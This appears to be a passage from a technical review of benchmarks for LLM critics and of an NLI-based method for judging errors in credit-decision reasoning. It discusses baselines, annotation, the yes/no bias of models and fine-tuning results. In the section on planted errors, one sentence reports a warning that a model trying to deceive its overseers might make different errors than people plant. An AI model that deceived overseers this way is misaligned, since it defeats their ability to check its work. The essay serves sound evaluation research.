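Many of the errors in ProcessBench are in the early steps, so a critic might do well by guessing from position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested this on flawed solutions from three of the four problem sets. Guessing by position scored at most 19 to 23 percent, whereas two fairly small language models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, scored 32 to 52 percent. The models' guesses also averaged near the middle of the solution, so they were not simply choosing early steps.

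These 2026 comparisons cover small or specially trained models, so they don't show how well current frontier models would do. But o1-mini already scored close to 88 on ProcessBench two years ago, and o3's results on BIG-Bench Mistake show how much newer reasoning models have improved. ProcessBench scores probably have little room left to distinguish the strongest critics.

Newer benchmarks require more of the model. In PRMBench, it must identify both the first wrong step and all the wrong steps, according to *GPRM* (2026). In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), it judges each step taken by an agent that uses tools, where a step may be an action instead of a claim. Steps can be positive, negative or neutral, and the two models examined in detail had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled positive.

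### Every faulty part of a long trace

Reasoning models write much longer traces than the ones in ProcessBench, often with several attempts at the same problem. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 such traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, covers mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning. The traces average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, one per subtask, and human annotators marked the sections that contained errors.

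The critic has to list all the faulty sections. He et al. calculate an F1 score for each trace and average the results. GPT-4-turbo had the highest average, 40.8. It correctly named the first faulty section in 57 percent of traces and at least one faulty section in 69 percent. The same critic's score on the same traces therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule.

It is also unclear how far 40.8 is above guessing. If 4 of 16 sections were faulty, a critic that flagged all 16 would score 40. He et al. say only that faulty sections are the minority, and their main results don't include such a critic. Without that comparison, I would not read the score as evidence of much skill.

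### A written critique

A critic can identify the flawed step but give the wrong reason. To rule this out, Recchia and colleagues use a Claude Sonnet model to judge whether the critic's explanation describes the same error as an expert's. Their benchmark, FindTheFlaws, has 2,432 samples that they consider reliable. The table shows four of the datasets, with the best score any tested model achieved on each task. The third column gives the F1 of a critic that accepts every item as correct, calculated from the number of correct and flawed items.

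| Dataset | Items | F1 for passing everything | Best F1 for the verdict | Flaws correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 222 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 80% |
| Theorem-based problems | 190 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 382 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Arguments about computer programs | 929 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 77% |

The strongest models in the test, o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from spring 2025, so current systems may do better. The last two columns use different measures, so one cannot simply subtract them. Comparing models is more informative. On graduate-level science, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at explaining the flaws, which a verdict score alone would not show.

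The hardest dataset contains arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, an argument might correctly say that a program has a bug but describe a bug that isn't there. A correct credit decision with bad reasons is another example. The best model explained the flaw in 40 percent of the dataset's arguments and human experts in only 26 percent, so some of the difficulty may come from the labels.

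Requiring written critiques also excludes checkers that can't generate text. A benchmark described in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) normally requires a model to identify the first error, explain it and correct it, but the paper tests only whether models can find the error. A process reward model outputs only a score for each step, and an NLI encoder doesn't generate text either, so neither can be evaluated on the full benchmark.

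### Why a benchmark needs correct items

If every solution in a benchmark contains an error, a critic that always answers "incorrect" gets a perfect verdict score, so the score can't distinguish it from a critic that understands the solutions. Identifying the incorrect step is harder to get right by guessing, but the benchmark still doesn't penalize a critic for inventing errors in correct solutions.

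ProcessBench contains 1,179 correct solutions, and they change the ranking of the critics. These are the results that Zheng and colleagues report for its hardest problem set:

| Critic | Right step named in flawed solutions | Correct solutions passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 90.5% | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9% | 98.3% | 1.8 |
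| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 |

The small Llama model objects to almost every solution, including more than 99 percent of the correct ones, so it scores higher than the large Llama model when only flawed solutions are counted. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepts nearly every solution. The harmonic mean gives both models a score near zero, whereas a plain average would give Qwen2.5-Coder-7B almost 50.

BIG-Bench Mistake has too few error-free traces. About 78 percent of its traces contain a mistake, and only 6 of the 300 logical deduction traces are error-free. GPT-4's score rose from 39.8 to 52.9 percent when Tyen and colleagues asked about each step separately instead of showing it the whole trace. Across the models they compared, asking more questions also produced more false alarms on error-free traces. They note that the shortage of these traces makes step-by-step questioning look better than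 it is. They also tested whether finding a mistake predicts a wrong final answer. Calling every trace wrong would score 78 on their measure, and many combinations of model and prompt scored lower.

DeltaBench's annotators received traces whose final answers automatic checks had judged wrong, so few if any are free of errors. The benchmark penalises a critic for flagging sound sections, since that lowers precision, but it can't show whether the critic would approve a trace with no errors. It also especially disadvantages critics that tend to approve traces, a habit that would earn some points on a benchmark with clean traces. o1-mini, the leader on ProcessBench, scored 19.9 on DeltaBench, about half of GPT-4o-mini's 37.8. He et al. found that a closely related model, o1-preview, often assumed that a trace was correct without checking it properly.

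The explanation scores in FindTheFlaws have the same gap, because Recchia and colleagues calculate them only for flawed items. Readers have to consider them alongside the verdict scores, which also cover correct items.

### Natural and planted errors

CriticBench, BIG-Bench Mistake, ProcessBench and DeltaBench use errors that models made on their own. A critic would meet these errors in practice, but people have to find them first, and they often disagree. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues added annotators, up to five, until three agreed on the same step, and still discarded about 30 percent of the solutions. Among the solutions they kept from the hardest problem set, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48 percent of the flawed ones, compared with 80 percent of the correct ones. The discarded cases may include the hardest problems, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the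 benchmark is probably easier than real checking.

Annotators agreed closely on four of the tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, with an alpha of at least 0.979, because anyone can see, for example, whether a list of words is in alphabetical order. The truth is much harder to establish in medicine. In the longer version of the FindTheFlaws paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), two clinicians answered each of 319 questions, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. For 97 questions, neither chose the official answer, and the researchers marked those questions as unreliable.

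Planting an error, as Mittal and Arike do in C2-Faith, avoids much of this work because whoever plants it knows where it is. For the theorem-based problems in FindTheFlaws, GPT-4 inserted the errors and the researchers checked and revised them. For graduate-level science, experts received drafts from GPT-4 and tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. They changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 unchanged.

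Editing a solution to insert an error can leave a trace. Suppose the loan solution originally said "24 monthly payments" and someone changed only that number to 12. Step 4 would still read "5,280 / 24 = 220 euros". A critic could find the error by noticing that the two steps don't match, without knowing how many months there are in two years. Recalculating step 4 removes this clue, but the new wording may still differ in style from the rest, and models react to style. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a model's own reasoning, without changing its meaning, made the model express less doubt and lowered its accuracy.

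Planted errors may also be the wrong kind, because people and models plant the mistakes that occur to them. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model trying to deceive its overseers might make quite different ones. The location of a planted error can also be disputed. When o3 saw the correct and flawed science solutions side by side, both labelled, its account of the first error matched the experts' in only 78.5 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the theorem-based problems. Some of these mismatches may be o3's mistakes, but a critic that sees only the flawed solution should not be expected to score 100 percent.

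FindTheFlaws contains both planted and natural errors, but in different subjects. The best models explained 87 percent of the planted errors in theorem-based problems, 80 percent of GPT-4's natural errors in medicine and 69 percent of the expert-revised errors in science. How easily a critic finds an error may therefore depend more on how well it is hidden than on whether it was planted, but the subjects differ too much to be sure.

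## How does a natural language inference model act as a judge?

Using an NLI model as a judge requires expressing each kind of error as a relationship between a premise and a hypothesis. Wu and colleagues make two such comparisons for each reasoning point, reduce each result to one number, and use that number to pass or flag the point.

### Two comparisons for each reasoning point

In the credit data, the first sentence of a response gives the verdict and every later sentence is a reasoning point.

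| Check | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The applicant's profile | The reasoning point |
| Causal | The reasoning point | The verdict |

The factual check tests each reasoning point against the profile, and the causal check assumes the point is true and tests the verdict against it. A response with six points therefore needs 12 comparisons, and the 1,872 points in the dataset need 3,744 per judge model.

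Leaving the profile out of the causal check separates factual errors from causal ones. "She has large savings" is false, but it would be a good reason to expect repayment, so it should fail the factual check and pass the causal one. The drawback is that each point has to support the verdict by itself. Suppose a model writes "She wants to borrow 5,000 euros" and then "She earns ten times that in a year". The size of the loan is a good sign only because of her income, but the causal check never puts the two sentences in the same premise.

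The factual check uses the whole profile as one premise, although Laban and colleagues had good results from splitting documents into sentences. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, object that splitting hides support spread over several sentences. They checked summaries of television scripts averaging about 6,000 tokens, and their results improved as they gave the model larger pieces of script, up to about 1,000 tokens.

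How much a long premise lowers accuracy also depends on the model's training. In one of Laban and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on MultiNLI reached a balanced accuracy of 56.4 percent with whole documents and 70.3 percent with single sentences. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1 percent with either. A loan profile is much shorter than a news article, so the choice between whole documents and single sentences probably matters less here.

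### The entailment score

For each pair of texts, an encoder outputs three numbers called logits, one per label. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to 1. Wu and colleagues then drop the neutral probability and calculate an entailment score:

entailment score = P(entail) / (P(entail) + P(contradict))

This step comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). A score below 0.5 flags an error, and the score is below 0.5 exactly when contradiction is more probable than entailment.

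Here is the loan trace with invented probabilities. It has a fourth point, "She owns her home", which the model made up. The first table gives the factual check, with the profile as the premise.

| Reasoning point | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nine years with one employer, so a steady income | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Pass |
| 2. Large savings | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | Flag |
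| 3. Fell behind on two loans, so dependable | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.71 | Pass |
| 4. Owns her home | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.60 | Pass |

In the causal check, each point is the premise and "The applicant has good credit" is the hypothesis.

| Reasoning point | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nine years with one employer, so a steady income | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.93 | Pass |
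| 2. Large savings | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.91 | Pass |
| 3. Fell behind on two loans, so dependable | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Flag |
| 4. Owns her home | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.88 | Pass |

The judge catches the errors in points 2 and 3, each in the right check, and passes point 1, which is sound. It also passes the invented house twice.

The outcome in point 3 could easily have been the opposite. An NLI model takes its premise as true, and this premise already includes the claim that the missed repayments make her "a dependable borrower", which is nearly the verdict. A reversed reason that includes its conclusion may therefore be harder to catch than the fact alone, "She fell behind on two earlier loans".

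### Scores from generative models

A generative model has no output labelled "entailment", so Wu and colleagues borrow a prompt from Lattimer and colleagues. It gives the premise and then asks "does this imply", followed by the hypothesis and "Yes or No?". The model doesn't have to write anything. Before it produces a token, it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and the method reads off the logits of "Yes" and "No". Lattimer and colleagues apply softmax to these two:

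score = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

Logits of 12 and 10 give a score of 0.88. Wu and colleagues, however, write that they use the logits themselves as P(entail) and P(contradict) and then divide as before. Taken literally, this would give 12/22, or 0.55, and because logits can be negative, the result could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They probably converted the logits into probabilities first, but anyone reproducing the scores should check the published notebooks.

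Lattimer and colleagues point out that the method ignores other spellings of the same answer. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.20 and lower-case "no" 0.40, the score is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, and the statement passes. Counting the lower-case "no" would reduce the score to 0.30/0.90, or 0.33.

For GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues sent the same prompt ten times and used the share of "Yes" answers as the score. This is a rough estimate with only eleven possible values. If the model has a 60 percent chance of answering "Yes" each time, there is a 17 percent chance that four or fewer of the ten answers will be "Yes" and a point that should pass will be flagged.

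A more serious problem is that "No" is the right answer to "does this imply" both when the premise contradicts the hypothesis and when it leaves the matter open. A generative model that follows the question exactly will flag the invented house, which the encoder in the example passes. It will also flag point 1 in the causal check, because nine years with one employer do not strictly imply good credit.

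The formula is the same for both kinds of model, but the test is stricter for the generative ones, which makes it hard to compare them fairly. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o was the strongest judge of factual errors but had no such lead on causal errors, as one would expect if it took "imply" literally. This result is also consistent with Wu and colleagues' explanation that language models are weak at causal reasoning. The researchers kept the prompt short to save computation and to avoid mistakes the model might make while writing out its reasoning. They list the lack of prompt engineering and the reliance on "Yes" and "No" probabilities as limitations that probably held the generative models back.

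### The order of "Yes" and "No"

A model's answer can also depend on whether the prompt ends with "Yes or No?" or "No or Yes?". Wu and colleagues ran both versions on all 1,872 points and compared the decisions with a chi-squared test. The order made a significant difference (p < 0.01) for every model except Llama-3.2-3B in the factual check and Llama-3.1-8B in both checks. But with that many points, a shift from 50 to about 54 percent "Yes" would reach that significance level, so the test does not show that the bias is large.

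They explain the Llama exceptions by saying that these models answered "No" to nearly everything, which left no room for variation. This seems inconsistent with their results table. A judge that always answers "No" flags every point and so catches every error, which would give an F1 of about 0.07 for factual errors. Both Llama models scored 0.00, so they caught almost none.

To reduce the bias, Wu and colleagues combine the two versions by voting. Normally they average the scores, so a point that scores 0.70 with one order and 0.40 with the other gets 0.55 and passes. When at least 95 percent of a model's answers are the same, they instead use "veto voting", which is meant to give the rare answer more weight. They don't spell out the procedure, but presumably one rare answer decides the result. If the model almost always answers "Yes", the single "No" behind the score of 0.40 would then flag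 the point. The choice of voting method is a heuristic that depends on the model's answers to all the other points.

Averaging over both orders cancels a model's preference for a place in the list, but not its preference for the word itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the two by also reversing the question, asking a model whether it approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. On a scale from -1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a total bias of -0.91 towards "No". Position accounted for -0.21 of this and the word for -0.70, so averaging over both orders would have left most of the bias.

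Reversing the question doesn't reveal every bias either. Huang found that some newer models are biased toward the affirmative verdict, whichever word or label expresses it. This bias was largest, at 0.42, in GPT-5.6-Luna, whose ordinary yes-no bias was close to zero. Huang tested the models on moral dilemmas, and the biases may be smaller when a model has a text to check against.

Other work also finds a bias towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, and mostly found the opposite, with models favouring "no" even where it meant agreement. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), the bias towards "no" averaged 0.11 on plain questions. Phrasing the questions negatively did not reliably remove it, and the bias changed direction in 19 of 48 combinations of model and language. A bank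 that added a reversed question to its prompt would therefore also have to measure the new question's bias.

If a model leans towards "No" about equally for every pair, all the scores will be lower. The judge would still rank the points in the same order from most to least suspicious, but too many would fall below 0.5.

### What the judge loses without the neutral class

The invented house passed with a score of 0.60 because the formula uses only the 10 percent of probability that the encoder did not assign to neutral. Within that 10 percent, entailment had slightly more than contradiction. If those two values were swapped, the score would be 0.40 and the judge would flag the point, even though the encoder would still assign 90 percent probability to the profile neither supporting nor contradicting it.

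Manakul and colleagues used the formula under quite different conditions. They wanted to detect made-up statements without any source text. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages and then 20 more versions of each, on the theory that a model repeats what it knows but varies what it invents. Each version served as a premise for every sentence in the original passage, and they averaged the resulting scores. (Theirs is a contradiction score, which is 1 minus the entailment score.)

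Averaging over 20 premises can even out small accidental differences like the one between 0.06 and 0.04. Manakul and colleagues also measured how well the scores ranked sentences, which does not require a cut-off at 0.5. The credit method uses one profile, one comparison per point and a fixed cut-off, so an accidental difference can decide the result.

Both papers justify the formula partly by noting that it keeps the score between 0 and 1. Ordinary probabilities already lie in that range, so this is no reason to drop the neutral class. The sample code for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, a popular NLI encoder, also drops the neutral class, but does so to sort texts by topic, with hypotheses such as "This text is about politics".

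Other current detectors score the same three probabilities differently. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the plain probability of entailment, so neutral counts against a claim. *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses the plain probability of contradiction, so neutral counts in the claim's favour. With a cut-off of 0.5, the invented house would fare as follows:

| What the detector uses | Value | Result |
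|---|---|---|
| Entailment score | 0.60 | Pass |
| Probability of entailment | 0.06 | Flag |
| Probability of contradiction | 0.04 | Pass |

One can also build the stricter standard into training. Laurer trained an encoder on about 1.28 million pairs labeled either entailment or not-entailment, so neutral and contradictory pairs fall into the same class.

In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, the best summary checker had the same balanced accuracy, 74.0 percent, with the entailment, contradiction and neutral probabilities as with only the first two. This does not show that the neutral class is unimportant. The checker received the entailment and contradiction probabilities separately, and because all three add up to 1, those two determine the neutral probability. Dividing one of the two by their sum loses that information.

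The entailment score may still be useful in the factual check, because reasoning points mix facts with interpretation. For the claim that nine years with one employer "points to a steady income", an encoder might reasonably give probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.53 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. A check based on the plain probability of entailment would then flag a sound point, whereas the entailment score is 0.96. Of the 1,872 points, 1,800 have no factual error, so wrongly flagging a fifth of those 1,800 would produce 360 false alarms, compared with 72 real errors.

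A possible compromise is to keep the entailment score but also flag any point whose neutral probability is above about 0.8. This would catch the invented house without flagging the steady income. Wu and colleagues don't try this, but their fine-tuning may partly solve the problem because it trains the encoder on only two labels, taken from the annotators' decisions. If the annotators marked made-up details as factual errors, the encoder learns to treat them as contradictions.

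### A test of direction

Dropping the neutral class makes much more sense in the causal check. None of the four points had an entailment probability above 0.25, so the stricter standard would flag them all, including the sound one. Although these numbers are invented, low entailment probabilities are to be expected here, because a good reason makes a verdict more likely but seldom settles it. For example, an applicant with a steady job may still have large debts.

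Even explanations that people write carefully usually do not strictly entail their conclusions. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated samples of human-written explanations from three datasets into formal logic and found that most were not valid arguments. In one example, the question was which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer was seed type. The explanation was six sentences long and included the statements that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired traits.

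The argument still had two gaps. The explanation left out that the environment affects *only* acquired traits, and the argument needed a further premise connecting a change in the environment with the environment itself. Formal logic is a stricter standard than NLI, but the step from one fact about an applicant to a verdict on her credit is also much longer than either gap.

Without the neutral class, the causal check tests whether the point counts for or against the verdict, rather than whether it proves the verdict. This matches how the annotators labelled causal errors in the credit data. Wu and colleagues don't give this as their reason for dropping the class, and cite only SelfCheckGPT as precedent.

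The nearest established task is defeasible NLI, which *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) describes. The model is given a premise that leaves a hypothesis open, and judges whether a new sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the premise might be that people are sitting around a table, and the hypothesis that they are having a work meeting. A new sentence saying that they are toddlers makes the hypothesis less likely. In the loan case, the premise could be the rest of the profile, the hypothesis "good credit", and the new sentence the missed repayments. This would also let the judge consider the other facts about the applicant, which the causal check leaves out.

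Standard NLI encoders have not learned this task. Their training teaches them to assign a high probability to neutral when the premise leaves the hypothesis open, but does little to teach them to divide the small remaining probability between entailment and contradiction according to which way the premise leans. Whether that division carries any information about direction has to be tested. In the credit data, the encoders identified the direction only modestly better than chance before fine-tuning.

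The score is least informative for irrelevant reasons. "She is 41" might get 0.01 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. The annotators would pass this reason, and so does the judge at 0.5, but the judge would flag it if the contradiction value were even slightly higher than the entailment value.

### The fixed threshold

Wu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for every model and both checks. They say their dataset is small, and setting points aside to choose a threshold would leave less training data and increase the risk of overfitting. This is a fair argument for the fine-tuned models, but the models they used without fine-tuning needed no training data. For those, they could have chosen a threshold on two thirds of the points and tested it on the other third, using the same three-way split as for fine-tuning.

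Their results suggest this would have helped. Before fine-tuning, the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large had an AUROC of 0.84 for factual errors but a balanced accuracy of only 0.67 at the fixed threshold. With an AUROC that high, some threshold must give a balanced accuracy above 0.71. Otherwise, recall would never exceed the false positive rate by more than 0.42, and the AUROC could be at most 0.83. However, the best threshold for these examples might not be the best for new ones.

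Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of their six datasets, using validation sets of 634 to 1,281 summaries. Lattimer and colleagues used the optimal threshold when they compared their F1 score with GPT-4's on the television scripts. They don't mention using a separate validation set to choose it, so their score may be a best case.

In the credit data, each combination of model and check would need its own tuned threshold, because the bias towards "No" differs between models and the two checks use the score for different purposes. The main obstacle would be the shortage of factual errors. A validation set with a fifth of the points would contain about 14 factual errors, so a single error would change the measured recall by about seven percentage points. All the points about one applicant should stay on the same side of the split, because three models wrote about the same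 100 people and often relied on the same facts.

The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error costs a bank nine times as much as a false alarm, the bank should flag every point with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. But this only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of points scored 0.8 are correct.

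Lattimer and colleagues measure calibration by grouping outputs with similar scores, comparing each group's average score with the share that is correct, and averaging the gaps. For one version of their system, the average gap was 0.108 over eleven datasets but ranged from 0.019 to 0.215, so good calibration on one kind of text does not reliably carry over to another. Dropping the neutral class makes the score even harder to read as a probability. The invented house would appear to have a 60 percent chance of being supported by the profile, although the encoder's original probability was 6 percent.

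## How well did this method do on financial reasoning?

Only 72 of the 1,872 reasoning points in the credit data contain a factual error, so even a fairly good detector will mostly raise false alarms. A detector that catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 20 percent of the other points would raise about 418 flags, of which 58 would be right and 360 wrong. It would still help a reviewer, who could find 80 percent of the errors by reading only the 22 percent of points that were flagged, but a bank could not let it reject points on its own.

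Causal errors are more common, at 329. The same detector would raise about 572 flags for causal errors, and 263 of them, or 46 percent, would be correct. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80 for both types of error, but its F1 is 0.24 for factual errors and 0.58 for causal ones.

F1 and AUPRC need a separate baseline for each check. Random ranking gives an AUPRC of about 0.04 for factual errors and 0.18 for causal errors. Flagging every point gives an F1 of 0.07 and 0.30, respectively.

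### Results without fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues first tested ten judges as their developers released them. Three were encoders already trained for NLI on general-purpose data, six were open language models from the same families as the models that generated the reasoning points, and one was GPT-4o. Five of the open models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The sixth, Phi-3.5-MoE, has 60.8 billion but uses only 6.6 billion at a time.

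| Judge | Factual: balanced accuracy | Factual: AUPRC | Factual: AUROC | Causal: balanced accuracy | Causal: AUPRC | Causal: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance* | *0.50* | *0.04* | *0.50* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.50* |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| BART-large | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
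| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

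On factual errors, GPT-4o had the best balanced accuracy, but two of the encoders ranked the points better. By rough counts derived from the F1 and balanced accuracy, GPT-4o caught about 44 of the 72 errors and raised about 158 false alarms, while DeBERTa caught about 29 and raised about 104. A little over a fifth of each model's flags were correct, so GPT-4o's advantage came mostly from flagging more points. DeBERTa could also have flagged more points with a higher threshold.

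The causal results are much worse. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.52 is close to chance, and its F1 of 0.31 is about what it would get by flagging everything. Given its balanced accuracy of 0.51, it must have flagged at least three quarters of the points, and probably nearly all of them. A literal reading of "imply" in the prompt would produce this pattern.

Three of the small models did worse than chance. Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini both had an AUROC of 0.39, so they usually gave a reversed reason a higher score than a sound one. With so many data points, this is too far from 0.50 to be due to chance. Reversing Phi-3.5-mini's scores would give an AUROC of 0.61, slightly better than DeBERTa's, so the scores do carry some information about causal errors.

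Wu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. One possible cause is that reversed reasons tend to state their conclusion, as point 3 in the loan trace does, whereas a sound point may give only the fact. A model that relies on a stated link would then score the bad reason higher. Cutting the points down to their facts and scoring them again would be an easy test.

### Two general claims in the abstract

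Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that NLI with either kind of model "exhibits statistically significant capability in detecting factual and causal issues". They tested this by comparing the entailment scores of points with and without errors in a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This tests whether one group's scores tend to rank below the other's, so it measures much the same thing as AUROC.

All three encoders passed both checks without tuning (p < 0.01). Four of the six open language models passed the factual check, but the two Llama models did not. None of the six clearly passed the causal check. Phi-3.5-MoE came closest with a p-value of 0.05, while both Gemma models and Phi-3.5-mini were above 0.90. The claim therefore holds for encoders and for fine-tuned language models, but not for untuned language models looking for causal errors.

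The test is also easy to pass. With 329 errors among 1,872 points, an AUROC of about 0.53 is enough for p < 0.05. That threshold assumes the points are independent, but each applicant accounts for about 19 of them.

Wu and colleagues support the second claim, that language models do worse than encoders, by counting pairwise comparisons. On the factual errors, an encoder gave the erroneous points significantly lower scores than a language model did in 17 of 21 untuned comparisons and 15 of 18 tuned ones. This is a strange way to compare judges, since a broken judge that scored every point 0.01 would win every time. A matching test on the correct points would expose such a judge, but the counts of 17 and 15 don't include one.

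The claim still holds when the models are compared by AUROC, which is a better comparison. The encoders score higher in 20 of the 21 untuned factual comparisons and all 21 causal ones. The only exception is the factual comparison between RoBERTa and GPT-4o, where GPT-4o scores higher.

The encoders beat language models that had to answer a bare question in one word. The encoders were trained on many labelled NLI pairs, while the language models got no examples, no room to reason and no definition of a causal error, even though the annotators' rule would fit in one sentence. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. The result is good evidence that a small encoder is the better choice for this yes-or-no setup, but we can't infer much from it about how a current model would do with proper instructions.

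### Results after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples of the task. Wu and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation, which means they divided the data into thirds, trained on two, tested on the other, and repeated this until they had tested on each third. They trained every model for five epochs (passes through the training data) with the same learning rate. The encoders learned to output "entailment" or "contradiction", and the language models learned to answer "Yes" or "No".

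They tuned every open model in three ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which takes far less memory. Last-layer tuning changes only the final layer. The table gives F1 scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA.

| Judge | Factual, full | Factual, LoRA | Causal, full | Causal, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
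| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BART-large | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

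Tuning greatly improved RoBERTa's error detection. Before tuning, it caught roughly 23 of the 72 factual errors and raised 150 false alarms. After full tuning, it caught about 61 and raised about 12. It also caught roughly 310 of 329 causal errors, with 35 false alarms. A bank could use a detector like this if it performed as well on new loans.

The encoders did almost as well with LoRA as with full tuning, so this level of accuracy does not need expensive hardware. The language models mostly did far worse with LoRA. This may be partly because the learning rate was 1e-5 throughout, and practitioners usually set it higher for LoRA than for full tuning. Last-layer tuning was weaker for most models. DeBERTa's causal F1 stayed at 0.37, although BART's rose from 0.34 to 0.57.

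Larger models were not reliably better. After full tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.38 on factual errors, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.74. Wu and colleagues did not adjust the settings for each model because they wanted to show that tuning helps, not to get the highest possible scores. Each training run also contained only about 48 factual errors, so chance differences in a few examples could change a score substantially.

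The test results are uncertain for the same reason. If RoBERTa catches 61 of 72 errors, its true recall could plausibly be from 75 to 91 percent, even assuming the errors are independent.

Precision would also change with the error rate of the model that writes the reasons. About 83 percent of the tuned RoBERTa's factual flags are right. If a stronger model made factual errors in only 1 percent of its points, and RoBERTa's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, RoBERTa would catch about 16 of the 19 errors in 1,872 points and raise 13 false alarms. Only 56 percent of its flags would then be right.

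### One applicant in both training and test data

The three writing models all received the same 100 profiles, so each applicant has about 19 of the 1,872 points. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they kept each applicant's points together when dividing the data for training and testing, but the published notebooks should show this. If they instead shuffled all the points and split them into thirds, about 12 of an applicant's 19 points would be in the training data when the others were tested.

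This matters a great deal in the factual check. Suppose Llama and Gemma both wrote that an applicant with almost no savings had large savings. If Llama's sentence is in the training data with the label "error", the judge can flag Gemma's sentence by matching it to that example, which has the same profile and the same false claim. An F1 of 0.84 after training on only 48 factual errors would be much less surprising if some of the test errors were near copies of training errors.

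The gain may also have an innocent explanation. DeBERTa's AUROC was already 0.84 before tuning, so it could separate many false points from true ones and needed to learn little more than where to set the cutoff. But its AUROC rose to 0.99 after tuning, so its ranking improved too. Only a split by applicant can show how much of that improvement carries over to applicants it hasn't seen.

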